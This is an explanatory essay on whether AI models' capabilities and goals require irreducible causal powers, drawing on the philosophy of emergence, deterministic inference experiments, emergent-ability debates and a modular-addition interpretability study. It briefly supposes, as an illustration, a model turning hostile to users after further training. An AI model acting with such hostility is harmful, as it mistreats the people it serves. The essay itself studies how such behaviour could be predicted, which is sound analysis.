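# Do the goals and capabilities of trained AI systems require irreducible causal powers?

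## The question and the terms it needs

A whole-system attribution is a statement that ascribes a goal, capability or trait to an AI model as a whole rather than to any one component. People who work with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make such statements daily. For example, a user may say that a model can add, that it wants to finish the task, and that it has become hostile after further training.

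Each statement may require very little of the model. "It can add" may mean only that the model gives correct sums and would do so for numbers nobody has tried yet. Or it may require something inside the model that produces the correct answers in the right way, just as "it wants to finish the task" may require an inner state that stands for the finished task and steers the output. On a much stronger reading, the model as a whole has a causal power that its parts and their arrangement do not supply. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether living things and minds have such powers, and most of the vocabulary for asking the question about trained models comes from that debate.

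### What a trained network is

A language model is an artificial neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes such a network as layers of simple connected units, or "neurons". Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the total and passes on the result. For example, if 3 and 4 arrive over connections with weights 2 and −1, the total is (2 × 3) + (−1 × 4) = 2. A common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit passes on 2. Everything the network does is arithmetic of roughly this difficulty, repeated billions of times.

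Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. An optimisation program runs the network on one example after another, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers usually then train the model on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. The weights stay fixed after training ends. The activations are the numbers that the units compute from the weights for a given input, and they differ from input to input. The model consists of its weights, its activations and its architecture, which is the plan by which the layers connect.

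One pass through the network turns a stretch of text into a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes. An agent is a model in a larger loop, where a surrounding program treats some of the output as instructions, such as to open a file or run code, carries them out and adds the results to the text before the next pass. Saying that an agent "wants to finish the task" is therefore usually a statement about hundreds or thousands of passes. The weights do not change between passes, and in the simplest set-up the only new input one pass provides to the next is text.

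Nobody writes the rules of addition, or a desire to finish a task, into a network's weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify how the network learns from data, but not how it will produce a result. They find out what a new model can do by testing it. The tests show how the whole model behaves, and the programmers then describe the model as a whole.

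### Powers, dispositions, supervenience and reduction

A causal power is a property's capacity to bring about effects, taken as a real feature of the thing that has the property. A realist about powers holds that a refrigerator magnet's magnetism is something in the magnet that produces its pull on steel, and that anything with that property must attract steel under suitable conditions. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, "the magnet has the power to attract steel" sums up a pattern. Pieces of steel near such objects regularly move towards them, and a piece that came near would do so too. The Humean sees no need for anything further that makes the pattern hold.

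A disposition is a property that consists in what a thing would do under given conditions. A glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if no one ever strikes it. The simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C obtained. This is too simple, because a dead electrical wire could be attached to a device that would make it live the moment a conductor touched it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but while dead it has no disposition to conduct. David Lewis therefore added a condition. The object must have some intrinsic property, one that does not depend on its surroundings, which would join with C in causing M if the object kept it long enough. For a live wire, that property might be its free electrons.

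Lewis's version has its own problems (a glass in thick packing seems fragile, although it would survive the blow). But it requires only that a disposition have some causal basis in the thing, and it leaves open what kind of causation that is. Lewis himself was a Humean, and did not believe in irreducible powers. One can therefore say that a model has the disposition to give correct sums without taking a side on whether such powers exist. The terms are easy to confuse, since "capability", "ability" and "power" have all been used to mean dispositions.

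Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones when there can be no difference at the higher level without a difference at the lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco painting down to the last molecule of pigment. Her copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because the arrangement of the pigment fixes those, but it has a different painter and may have a different price. In a similar example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the ink on a dollar bill fixes its pattern, but whether the bill is genuine also depends on who printed it and where. Likewise, two copies of a model with the same weights and architecture, under exactly the same conditions, would get the same sums right, even if their developer had released only one of them.

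Supervenience constrains how properties vary together but doesn't explain why they do. A circle's area supervenes on its radius and its radius on its area, but they can't each explain the other. The "cannot" in the definition also varies in strength. A metal's electrical and thermal conductivity vary together because of a law of physics, and if that law could have been otherwise, so could the link between them. Two perfect spheres of the same volume, however, would have the same surface area under any laws. So finding that a model's capabilities supervene on its weights and activations would not settle whether the whole model has powers of its own, because a new basic law tying such powers to the parts would also produce supervenience.

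Reduction is a closer relation than supervenience. Heat, for example, reduces to the kinetic energy of molecules. The molecular account explains what heat does, and heat is nothing "over and above" that energy, a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* takes from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. Philosophers agree that reduction requires supervenience. Whether supervenience is enough depends on what else one requires, such as strict identity of the properties or an explanation that someone could follow. Many philosophers of mind, who call themselves non-reductive physicalists, accept that every particular thought is a physical event but deny that kinds of thought correspond to kinds of physical event.

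Something that has been reduced to more basic things is usually still real. Heat still burns fingers after physics has explained it. Philosophers speak of elimination when an explanation drops the thing instead, as happened to demons when physicians began to explain madness by looking to the brain. Debates about language models often confuse reduction with elimination. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a model was trained to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does and it therefore cannot reason. Even a complete account of how a model predicts tokens could turn out to be an account of how it reasons.

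### Three meanings of "irreducible"

People call a capability of a language model irreducible, or emergent, for different reasons. Some mean that nobody predicted it. CSET notes that "emergence" in machine learning has come to mean abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as developers build larger models, with three-digit addition as a much-cited case. Whether an ability is unpredicted depends on what forecasters knew beforehand, so it can change without any change in the model, for example when somebody finds a better measure of progress. Researchers can also often trace a surprising ability to its sources once the model exists. A model that produces plausible chess moves is less surprising to someone who knows that its training text contained thousands of chess games.

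Others mean that an account of the parts does not usefully explain what the whole does. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau separates this claim about explanation from any claim about causes. Sometimes a formula can give a system's state at any future time, he notes, but sometimes the only way to work out what the system will do is to simulate it, step by step and part by part. A simulation is still a derivation from the parts, but a person who followed every step might not understand why the result came out as it did. For example, someone could work out a model's answer to 47 + 85 by doing every multiplication in the network on paper, get 132, and still have no idea how the model adds.

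The third meaning is causal. A whole has an irreducible causal power if that power is not identical with any power of its parts, and the powers of the parts, as arranged, neither fix nor include it. The definition needs the words "as arranged" because a bicycle can carry a rider and a heap of bicycle parts cannot. Bicycles still have no irreducible powers, because the frame, wheels and chain in their proper places supply everything a bicycle does. The question is whether trained models have irreducible powers in this sense, and whether "it can add" or "it has become hostile" would be false without them.

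None of the three meanings implies another. Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a larger model will predict ordinary text, because that skill improves smoothly with scale, but nobody can give a useful weight-by-weight explanation of it. A causally irreducible power can also be predictable. If a certain arrangement of parts always produced it, anyone who had seen this happen once or twice could expect it the next time. A surprising result in a training run is therefore poor evidence of a new causal power, and becoming able to predict that result is no evidence against one.

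### Weak and strong emergence

Emergence is weak when a whole has properties that its parts lack and that deserve their own description, but the parts still determine everything the whole does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, whose behaviour depends on the dust and air that make it up but can be understood rather well without knowing any particle physics. Emergence is strong when a whole has a fundamentally new causal power, so that the laws of the parts alone do not determine what happens. The usual candidate is conscious experience.

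Both ideas descend from a group of British writers. John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that causes do not always add together as two forces on a cart do, and gave the elements of a living body as an example. He thought that living things obey further laws as well as the laws of physics. George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergence" in 1875. C. D. Broad gave the doctrine its most developed form in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He wrote that an emergent property of a whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes, even though every whole with the same parts in the same arrangement has it. Broad meant this as a claim about the world, but he stated it as a claim about what a perfectly informed person could deduce, which led to some of the later confusion between causes and predictions. Interest in the doctrine declined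 soon afterwards, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry closed gaps between the sciences that he had thought permanent. It revived in the 1970s with the study of complex systems.

Bedau defines strong emergence as the presence of "supervenient properties with irreducible causal powers", using "irreducible" in the causal sense. He reserves "weak emergence" for a narrower class than the tornado example suggests, in which the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts only in a complicated way. A circle has a shape and its points have none, but Bedau doesn't count this as weak emergence, because anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can see at once that they form a circle. In the cases he does count, the whole is irreducible in explanation even though its causes reduce to those of its parts. Critics object that a property of the whole then has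 nothing left to cause.

A note to CSET's explainer states that definitions of emergence under which no one could predict the whole from the parts even in principle, including strong emergence, "certainly do not apply to deep learning". That may well be right, but the note gives no argument for it.

### Real powers and irreducible powers

Whether powers are real is a separate question from whether any whole has irreducible ones, and some philosophers answer yes to the first and no to the second. Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson take powers seriously, and on their account, when a physical state realises a higher-level property, the property's powers are some of the state's powers. Thirst, for example, has fewer powers than the exact neural state that realises it. It can still matter in its own right, because the person would have been just as thirsty, and would still have reached for the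 glass, if the neural state had been slightly different. Both philosophers have also described what strong emergence would require. John Heil rejects higher-level properties. He allows that statements about cats and desires can be true, but holds that basic things and their arrangements make them true.

Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong, who are also realists about powers, defend strong emergence. On their account, when parts are organised in the right way, they cause the whole to have a new fundamental power. The parts always had a hidden disposition to do this.

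On the Humean side, Lewis held that everything true of the world supervenes on the local qualities of very small things and their arrangement in space and time, which leaves nothing for wholes to add. The fourth combination pairs a Humean view with irreducible powers. Humeans do not believe in powers as extra ingredients, but they can hold this position because some accounts define emergence by laws instead of powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites James van Cleve for the idea that an emergent property depends on its base only by a law of nature, and could have failed to accompany it had the laws been different. Van Cleve's account does not require a Humean view of laws, but a Humean who adopts it will mean by an "irreducible power" a basic regularity in the behaviour of wholes that does not follow from any regularities in the behaviour of their parts.

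| | The parts, as arranged, supply all the powers of the whole | The whole has a power that the parts, as arranged, do not supply |
|---|---|---|
| **Realist:** powers are real features of things | Shoemaker and Wilson on realised properties; Heil | O'Connor and Wong |
| **Humean:** talk of powers sums up regular patterns | Lewis | Law-based accounts such as van Cleve's, if laws are regularities |

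Realism about powers does not imply that they are irreducible. A realist can hold that a magnet really pulls on steel and that the pull comes entirely from the magnet's electrons and their alignment. So even a good argument that a model's skill at addition is a real causal power leaves open whether that power comes entirely from the model's weights and activations.

### What turns on the answer

The choice of reading determines what counts as evidence. Millière and Buckner observe that researchers studying the same system hold different, often unstated, assumptions about the mind, and that these determine which findings they treat as relevant. If "it can add" ascribes a disposition, we can check it by giving the model many sums in varied conditions. But performance can differ from competence. A model may pass a test because the answers were in its training text, or fail one for reasons unrelated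 to arithmetic.

If the statement "it can add" requires an inner cause, correct answers are not enough to establish it, and one also has to change something inside the model and observe the effect. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Lasri and colleagues, who erased from a model's activations the information about whether a noun was singular or plural. The model then did worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Finding the information without erasing it would have shown less, because the model might not have been using it. Experiments of this sort show that a part of the model affects its output, but not that the whole model has causal powers beyond those of its parts. So if "it can add" required an irreducible power, neither correct sums nor an experiment of this sort would establish that the model can add.

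Prediction is the more practical matter. Someone who gets three hostile answers from a model about computer code may want to know whether to expect hostility about cooking too. The three answers alone are not enough to tell. If the hostility comes from a disposition with a stable basis in the weights, there is some reason to expect more of it in conditions like those of the tests, and knowing its cause inside the model might help people predict what happens in untested conditions. It is hard to see what an irreducible power would add to these predictions. People correctly predict that a hammer will break a glass without supposing that the glass has any power beyond those of its molecules in their arrangement. If a model had an irreducible power that affected its output, a complete and correct calculation from its weights and input would sometimes wrongly predict what it does next.

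## Rerunning a language model exactly: does the whole add anything to its parts?

Language models sometimes give answers that their weights and input do not seem to settle. A user can send a model the same question twice and get two different replies, even after switching off every source of deliberate randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, traces these differences to their source and removes them. ("Inference" is the engineers' word for running a trained model.)

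### One question asked a thousand times

Some variation between answers is deliberate. The program that picks each token usually draws it at random, favoring tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

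Thinking Machines Lab tested this with a version of Qwen3-235B, an openly available Alibaba model with about 235 billion weights. The lab sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens of each answer. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a difference in one word can lead to further differences later in the answer.

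The differences begin with rounding. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, much as a scientist writes 3450 as 3.45 × 10³. In a common format that keeps about 16 digits, two ways of grouping the same sum give different results:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Writing out 10²⁰ + 0.1 exactly would take 22 digits, so the computer drops the 0.1, and subtracting 10²⁰ then gives 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Order also matters in less extreme sums. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. The lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A large model's activations come from very long sums, and if two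 tokens have almost the same probability, a difference in the last few digits can change which one the program picks.

Rounding can make the order of addition matter, but it doesn't explain why the order would change between runs. A common explanation was that the many cores of a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. The lab objected that multiplying the same two matrices on such a chip 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time, and that an ordinary pass through a language model has no step where the finishing order matters.

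The order of the additions changed because of other requests. A server handles many requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum for one request. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. The number of other users' requests therefore affects how the sums are grouped and rounded, but the text of those requests is not used in the calculation. In one demonstration, the lab multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25, in a test where single products could reach a million. Each calculation gave the same result every time the lab repeated it.

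The lab fixed the problem by rewriting the three kinds of operation that involve long sums, so that each sum is done in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, the new program always cuts a sum of 1,000 terms into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, where the old one might have cut it into two pieces or four depending on how many cores were free. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The new program is slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that LMSYS accepted the diagnosis later the same month and built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

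### Causal closure for a computation

Causal closure is the principle that if an effect at some level has a cause, it has a sufficient cause at that level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the principle for physics roughly as the claim that any fundamental physical effect has a purely fundamental physical cause. Strong emergence is incompatible with this, because a whole with a fundamentally new power would cause physical effects that the basic physical causes do not account for.

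Closure is easier to state for a computation than for the whole of physics. Suppose we list every number in a run in the order in which the computer produces it, as v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. The weights and the input come first. Every later number is the rounded result of a simple operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that come before it in the list:

vₖ = round(vᵢ + vⱼ) or vₖ = round(vᵢ × vⱼ), with i and j smaller than k.

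Anyone who knows the weights, the input, the order of the operations and the rounding rule can work through the operations to the last activation. At temperature zero, the activations fix the next token, which is added to the input for the next pass, and this repeats until the answer ends. The order of operations must be known because without it the Feynman request had 80 possible answers. If everyone's requests are counted as input to the server, it was deterministic even before the fix, and only a single user who could not see the other requests had reason to call it unpredictable.

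Strong emergence would predict a departure from this update rule. Suppose the arithmetic makes "Queens" slightly more probable than "New", and the model as a whole has some further power that makes it write "New York City" all the same. Then either some activation must differ from the rounded result of the numbers that went into it, or the program must pick a token that is not the most probable one. Both would be visible to anyone who recorded the activations. (The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used closure for the bolder conclusion that even ordinary higher-level causes have no work left to do, which matters for the CoinRun agent below.)

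Exact repetition counts most directly against a power that acts on some occasions and not on others. The 80 different answers seemed to leave open the possibility of such a power, but the variation disappeared once the lab fixed the order of some additions. A strongly emergent power could still act the same way every time. On C. D. Broad's view, the same parts in the same arrangement always give rise to it, so all 1,000 answers could depart from the arithmetic in exactly the same place.

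The lab's explanation of the 80 answers is better evidence against a regular power of this kind than the repetition is. The engineers reasoned only from how single sums behave and concluded that fixing their order would remove all the variation, which it did. The lab also compared the program that generates a model's answers with the separate program that trains the model. The two ordinarily give slightly different probabilities, but once both did the arithmetic in the same way, the measured difference stayed at exactly zero throughout a training run. A still more direct check, which the Feynman experiment did not include, would be to recompute a recorded pass one operation at a time on another machine, with the same order and rounding, and compare every activation. There is little reason to expect a mismatch, however, because the circuit that adds two numbers receives only those numbers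 and no information about whether they belong to a language model.

Broad's own test gives the same result. He asked whether someone who knew the parts only from other settings could deduce what the whole does. Engineers know how a chip adds and multiplies from cases unrelated to language models, and they need no other knowledge of the parts to deduce the model's answer about Feynman from its weights.

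### New powers and hidden dispositions

O'Connor and Wong claim that the whole has a new power. *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson 2024) lists them among those who think the whole depends on its parts through causation or a law of nature, while others appeal to composition or to the filling of a causal role. Other defenders of strong emergence hold that the whole gives its parts new powers, or that the parts change their nature once they belong to it. If the new power affects a language model's output at all, all of these views imply that some number in the computation will differ from the one the update rule gives.

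The emergentist's best argument concerns the evidence for closure. Physicists learn how particles behave mostly by studying a few at a time in simple conditions. If particles also have a hidden disposition that shows itself only in something as complex as a living brain, those experiments would never reveal it. Anyone who concludes from them that the same laws govern brains without any addition is therefore assuming what the emergentist denies. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers closure from simple experiments alone, but it is much weaker for Qwen3-235B, because that test covered the whole complex system, with all its weights, over answers 1,000 tokens long. A power that appeared only after the first few hundred tokens would still have had time to make a difference.

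Hidden dispositions also raise what philosophers call the collapse problem. If the parts had the disposition all along, then complete knowledge of the parts would include it, and one could deduce what the whole will do. The supposedly new power then looks like another power of the parts, one they exercise only in combination. Defenders can reply that the base should exclude such dispositions, but they need a reason that does not presuppose strong emergence.

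Philosophers disagree about whether to define strong emergence by deduction or by powers. *Varieties of Emergence* calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Wilson defines it by powers, and *Emergence's Collapse Problem* reports her objection that failures of deduction are not distinctive of strong emergence. By her reasoning, if nobody had ever found out why there were 80 answers in the Feynman runs, that would not have supported the idea that the model had a power of its own. But if the arithmetic yields every token correctly, then no further power is affecting the tokens, on either definition.

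### Organised wholes and their circumstances

Critical realism, a school of philosophy of science and social science that began with Roy Bhaskar, attributes causal powers to wholes much more freely. *Emergence and the Realist Account of Cause* (Elder-Vass, 2005) counts a property as emergent if none of the parts has it alone and they do not have it as an unorganised heap. Water puts out fires, for example, though hydrogen and oxygen do not. A fence with a post box attached is only a heap, because the pair has no new power. By this standard a trained model plainly has emergent powers, because shuffling its 235 billion weights into a random order would leave it with the same weights but unable to write a sentence about Feynman.

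Elder-Vass calls these powers irreducible, but he accepts that we can often explain them by the parts and the relations between them. For example, water is liquid at room temperature because of the properties of hydrogen and oxygen atoms and the bonds they form. He denies only that such an explanation eliminates the whole, because the parts in their proper relations are "simply the higher-level entity under a different description". This argument supports the reality of the whole, but it does not show that the model has a power beyond those of its parts as arranged, since for Elder-Vass the power comes from the arrangement.

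Kim would not have called even this a new power. Bickhard (2015), in *The Metaphysics of Emergence*, reports that Kim thought a new configuration of particles can bring new causal regularities but no new causal powers, because all the causing happens among the basic particles. Campbell and Bickhard, in *Physicalism, Emergence and Downward Causation*, reply that modern physics has no basic particles, only processes of various sizes. If they are right, everything with causal power is organised, so being organised is no reason to deny that something has causal power. This reply may well defend the powers of wholes against Kim's argument, but it doesn't imply that the sums in a network differ from what the update rule gives. Terminology also varies between fields, and Patterson (2018) observes that what a physicist calls strong emergence often counts as weak for people who work on fundamental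 ontology.

A stronger-sounding claim of Bhaskar's is that laws "situate limits but do not dictate what happens within them", so several kinds of principle can control one event together. The Feynman experiment contains something like this. The network's definition does not specify the order in which to add up a sum, and the amount of traffic on the server determined that order. But the traffic acted through the ordinary workings of the program that divides sums among cores. Once the order was fixed, the remaining operations left nothing for another principle to determine.

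*Redefining emergence* (2024) argues that Elder-Vass's account has trouble answering reductionists and explaining how wholes affect their parts. It recommends that critical realists adopt "contextual emergence" instead. On this view, the lower level supplies necessary conditions for a higher-level property, but the property appears only if certain higher-level conditions also hold, and these could have been otherwise. The eight answers with "New York City" fit that description quite well, since they required a particular load on the server as well as the weights and the request. If contextual emergence means only that a thing's behaviour depends on its circumstances as well as its parts, the example supports it without involving any new power. If it means that even a complete description of the model, the server and all the requests would leave something out, the lab's results count against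 it as they do against O'Connor and Wong.

### What exact repetition leaves open

The experiment covered one model, one request and temperature zero, but none of these limits matters much for the argument. At higher temperatures the program uses random numbers to draw each token. Someone who records those numbers can treat them as a further input and still work through the rest of the run. The same holds for an agent if one records what its tools return.

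Exact repetition cannot rule out strong emergence in the physical hardware. A chip represents each binary digit by a voltage, and a range of voltages counts as a 1, so a strongly emergent power of the silicon could shift the voltages a little without changing any digit or answer. The arithmetic also leaves open whether silicon's ability to conduct is strongly emergent, because the update rule presupposes working transistors. Such powers would belong to the chip, whether it was running a language model or a spreadsheet. According to integrated information theory, discussed later, the causal power connected with consciousness is found in the hardware and not in the program. A running model might even have experiences that affect none of its numbers. Exact repetition could not detect these experiences, but they would not help to explain why the model's sums are correct.

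The result also doesn't carry over to brains. Nobody can return a person's brain to the same state 1,000 times and ask the person the same question each time, and nobody knows an update rule for neurons that we could check the way we check a rounded sum. According to Oxford University Press, Wilson's book on emergence argues that weak emergence is quite common and that free will is a case of strong emergence. Identical answers from a language model are not evidence against her argument about free will, though it may fail for other reasons.

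### Models as mathematical objects

In the case for closure, earlier activations counted as causes of later ones. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, denies that a machine-learning model contains causes in the strict sense. He argues that such models approximate mathematical functions and that people define and analyse them mathematically. They are also software, which several philosophers regard as an abstract specification that people create for a purpose. A particular computer can fail to meet the specification, so the specification cannot be identical with what any particular computer does. If a model is an abstract object of this kind, it has no causal powers, reducible or irreducible.

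Buijsman still explains why a model gives one output and not another, using conditionals such as "if the input had been different, the output would have been different", which he thinks can be true in mathematics as well as in physics. On his view, researchers who change an input or an internal value and recompute the output are tracing a mathematical dependence. Some facts about models do seem to need a mathematical explanation. For example, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, except in special cases, no system for scoring people from two groups can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once, and this limit doesn't depend on what happens on a chip.

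Buijsman's opponents reply that a running model is a physical process. He quotes Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who describe a network that reads mammograms and say that feeding in the image and carrying out each layer's operations are causal processes. Buijsman concedes that such processes occur on the chip, but holds that they are not what we want to understand when we ask about the model. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, also criticises Erasmus and colleagues for applying accounts of scientific explanation to neural networks as if the networks were like any other natural phenomenon. Non-causal explanations can complement causal ones, however. *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) explains the behaviour of networks by the abstract shape of their connections and presents this as an addition to explanations by mechanism.

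Buijsman himself needs the physical process to account for why we explain outputs by inputs and not inputs by outputs. Conditionals don't settle this, because they can run in both directions. If the output had been different, the input would have had to be different too, and some programs calculate the smallest change of input that would produce a desired output. He traces the direction of explanation to the order in which any computer must carry out the steps, and in an actual computer that is an order of causes and effects.

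The Feynman runs raise another problem for the mathematical view. Buijsman says that a computer gives the same answers as the abstract model as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. The lab's server had no broken hardware, and its software did what its programmers had written, yet it gave 80 answers where the abstract model should give one. Buijsman could reply that the order of the additions belongs in the specification, so the server was running several slightly different abstract models in turn. That reply is consistent, but which model the server ran at a given moment depended on how many other requests had arrived, and the number of requests cannot affect an abstract object.

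It seems best to let "the model" mean either the mathematical object or the physical process that runs it. "It can add" usually applies to every copy of the model on any machine and describes which outputs go with which inputs, so the mathematical reading suits it well. "It wrote 'New York City' because of the load on the server" is about one run, and server load can only affect a physical process. Neither reading gives the model an irreducible power, because an abstract model has no powers, and what the physical process writes is determined by the chip's operations and the order in which the chip carries them out.

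## Learning to add: sudden abilities and explanation by parts

Fixed arithmetic produces every word of a model's answer, but knowing this does not explain how the model adds, or why a smaller model of the same design cannot. The usual example is GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The researchers showed each model some worked examples, then asked it to add 2,000 pairs of random numbers below 1,000, and counted only exact answers as correct. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that the model with 6 billion weights got 1% of these sums right, the one with 13 billion 8%, and the one with 175 billion 80%.

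### A jump that depends on the marking

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from the smaller models. In their graphs, scores stay near chance as the models grow and then climb steeply. They put the start of three-digit addition at 13 billion weights, where the model got 8% of sums right. That is well above chance, because a model that always answered 999, the most common sum, would be right about 0.1% of the time.

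In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps may come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has four digits and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p⁴.

| Chance of getting one digit right (p) | Chance of getting all four right (p⁴) | Average number of wrong digits, 4(1 − p) |
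|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.2 |

A model whose accuracy on each digit rises from 0.5 to 0.95 goes from getting nearly every sum wrong to getting most of them right, while the number of wrong digits falls steadily.

By the same calculation, GPT-3's accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to values of p of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. The model with 13 billion parameters is about twice the size of the one with 6 billion, but the largest model is more than 13 times the size of the 13-billion one, or almost four doublings. So p rose more per doubling between the two smaller models than between the two larger ones. These figures are rough, since only about half the sums have four digits and a single token can contain several digits. Still, much of the apparent jump seems to come from the strict marking and the lack of a model between 13 and 175 billion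 parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their idea on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they rescored the GPT-3 models' answers by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct them, the scores improved smoothly with model size. Even when only exact answers counted, the small models did better than chance once the test had enough questions to detect it. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none. The team also produced apparently sudden abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

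The p⁴ formula is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, because errors in different digits are not independent. A missed carry, for example, can come from the same mistake that makes the digit before it wrong. Wei and colleagues had already considered the effect of marking and thought it explained only part of the pattern. It does not explain why a model's intermediate steps improve, and jumps also occur in classification tests, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking is all-or-nothing too. When they scored the probabilities that Google's LaMDA models gave to each option, the jumps they had found in those models disappeared.

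However, changing the score does not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two large multiple-choice exams during training. The probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, improved markedly only after the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty, so changing the scoring rule would not help a model with too few layers.

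Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under one score and gradual under a finer one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing marking but reports discontinuous changes even in measurements taken inside small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Lu and colleagues, whom Krakauer and colleagues cite, offer another explanation, that larger models are just better at using examples in the prompt. The largest GPT-3 model's results partly fit this, since it got only 34% of the three-digit sums right without examples in the prompt.

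Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that there is no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But graphs of this kind could not provide such evidence, because the smaller GPT-3 models are separate networks with their own weights, not parts of the largest one. To find out whether a network has a power that its own parts don't give it, we have to look inside that network.

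### Adding by turning a clock hand

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a small network trained only to add modulo 113. In this kind of addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach 113, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 100 + 50 makes 37 (150 − 113). The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions and tested it on the rest.

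The network is a transformer, the same type as GPT-3, but with only one layer. That layer has an attention stage, which moves information between positions in the input, followed by 512 units.

One can add modulo 113 by hand on a clock face with 113 equally spaced numbers. Starting with the hand at 100, one turns it forward by 50 places, and it goes past zero and stops at 37. The network does something similar, but it represents the direction of the hand by a cosine and a sine, which are the hand's two coordinates:

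1. The first set of weights turns each input into a direction. For the number a, it produces cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that determines how far the hand moves for each step from one number to the next. With k = 1 the hand moves one place, and with k = 14 it moves 14. The network uses five clocks at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

2. The attention stage and the 512 units combine the directions for a and b. They do this by two identities familiar from school trigonometry:

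   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

   The result is the direction in which the hand points after both turns.

3. The last set of weights compares this direction with the direction for every possible answer c, by a third identity:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

   This cosine has its highest value, 1, only when the two directions are the same, which happens when c is the correct answer.

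4. The network adds the scores from the five clocks, and the c with the highest total is its answer.

A single clock would be enough in perfect arithmetic, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. On the clock with k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 for the question 100 + 50, while the right answer, 37, scores 1. The other four clocks widen this gap, so if all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets only about 1.4.

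Nobody programmed this trigonometry. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the sines and cosines are just how the network carries out a simple idea, which is to represent numbers as rotations and combine the rotations.

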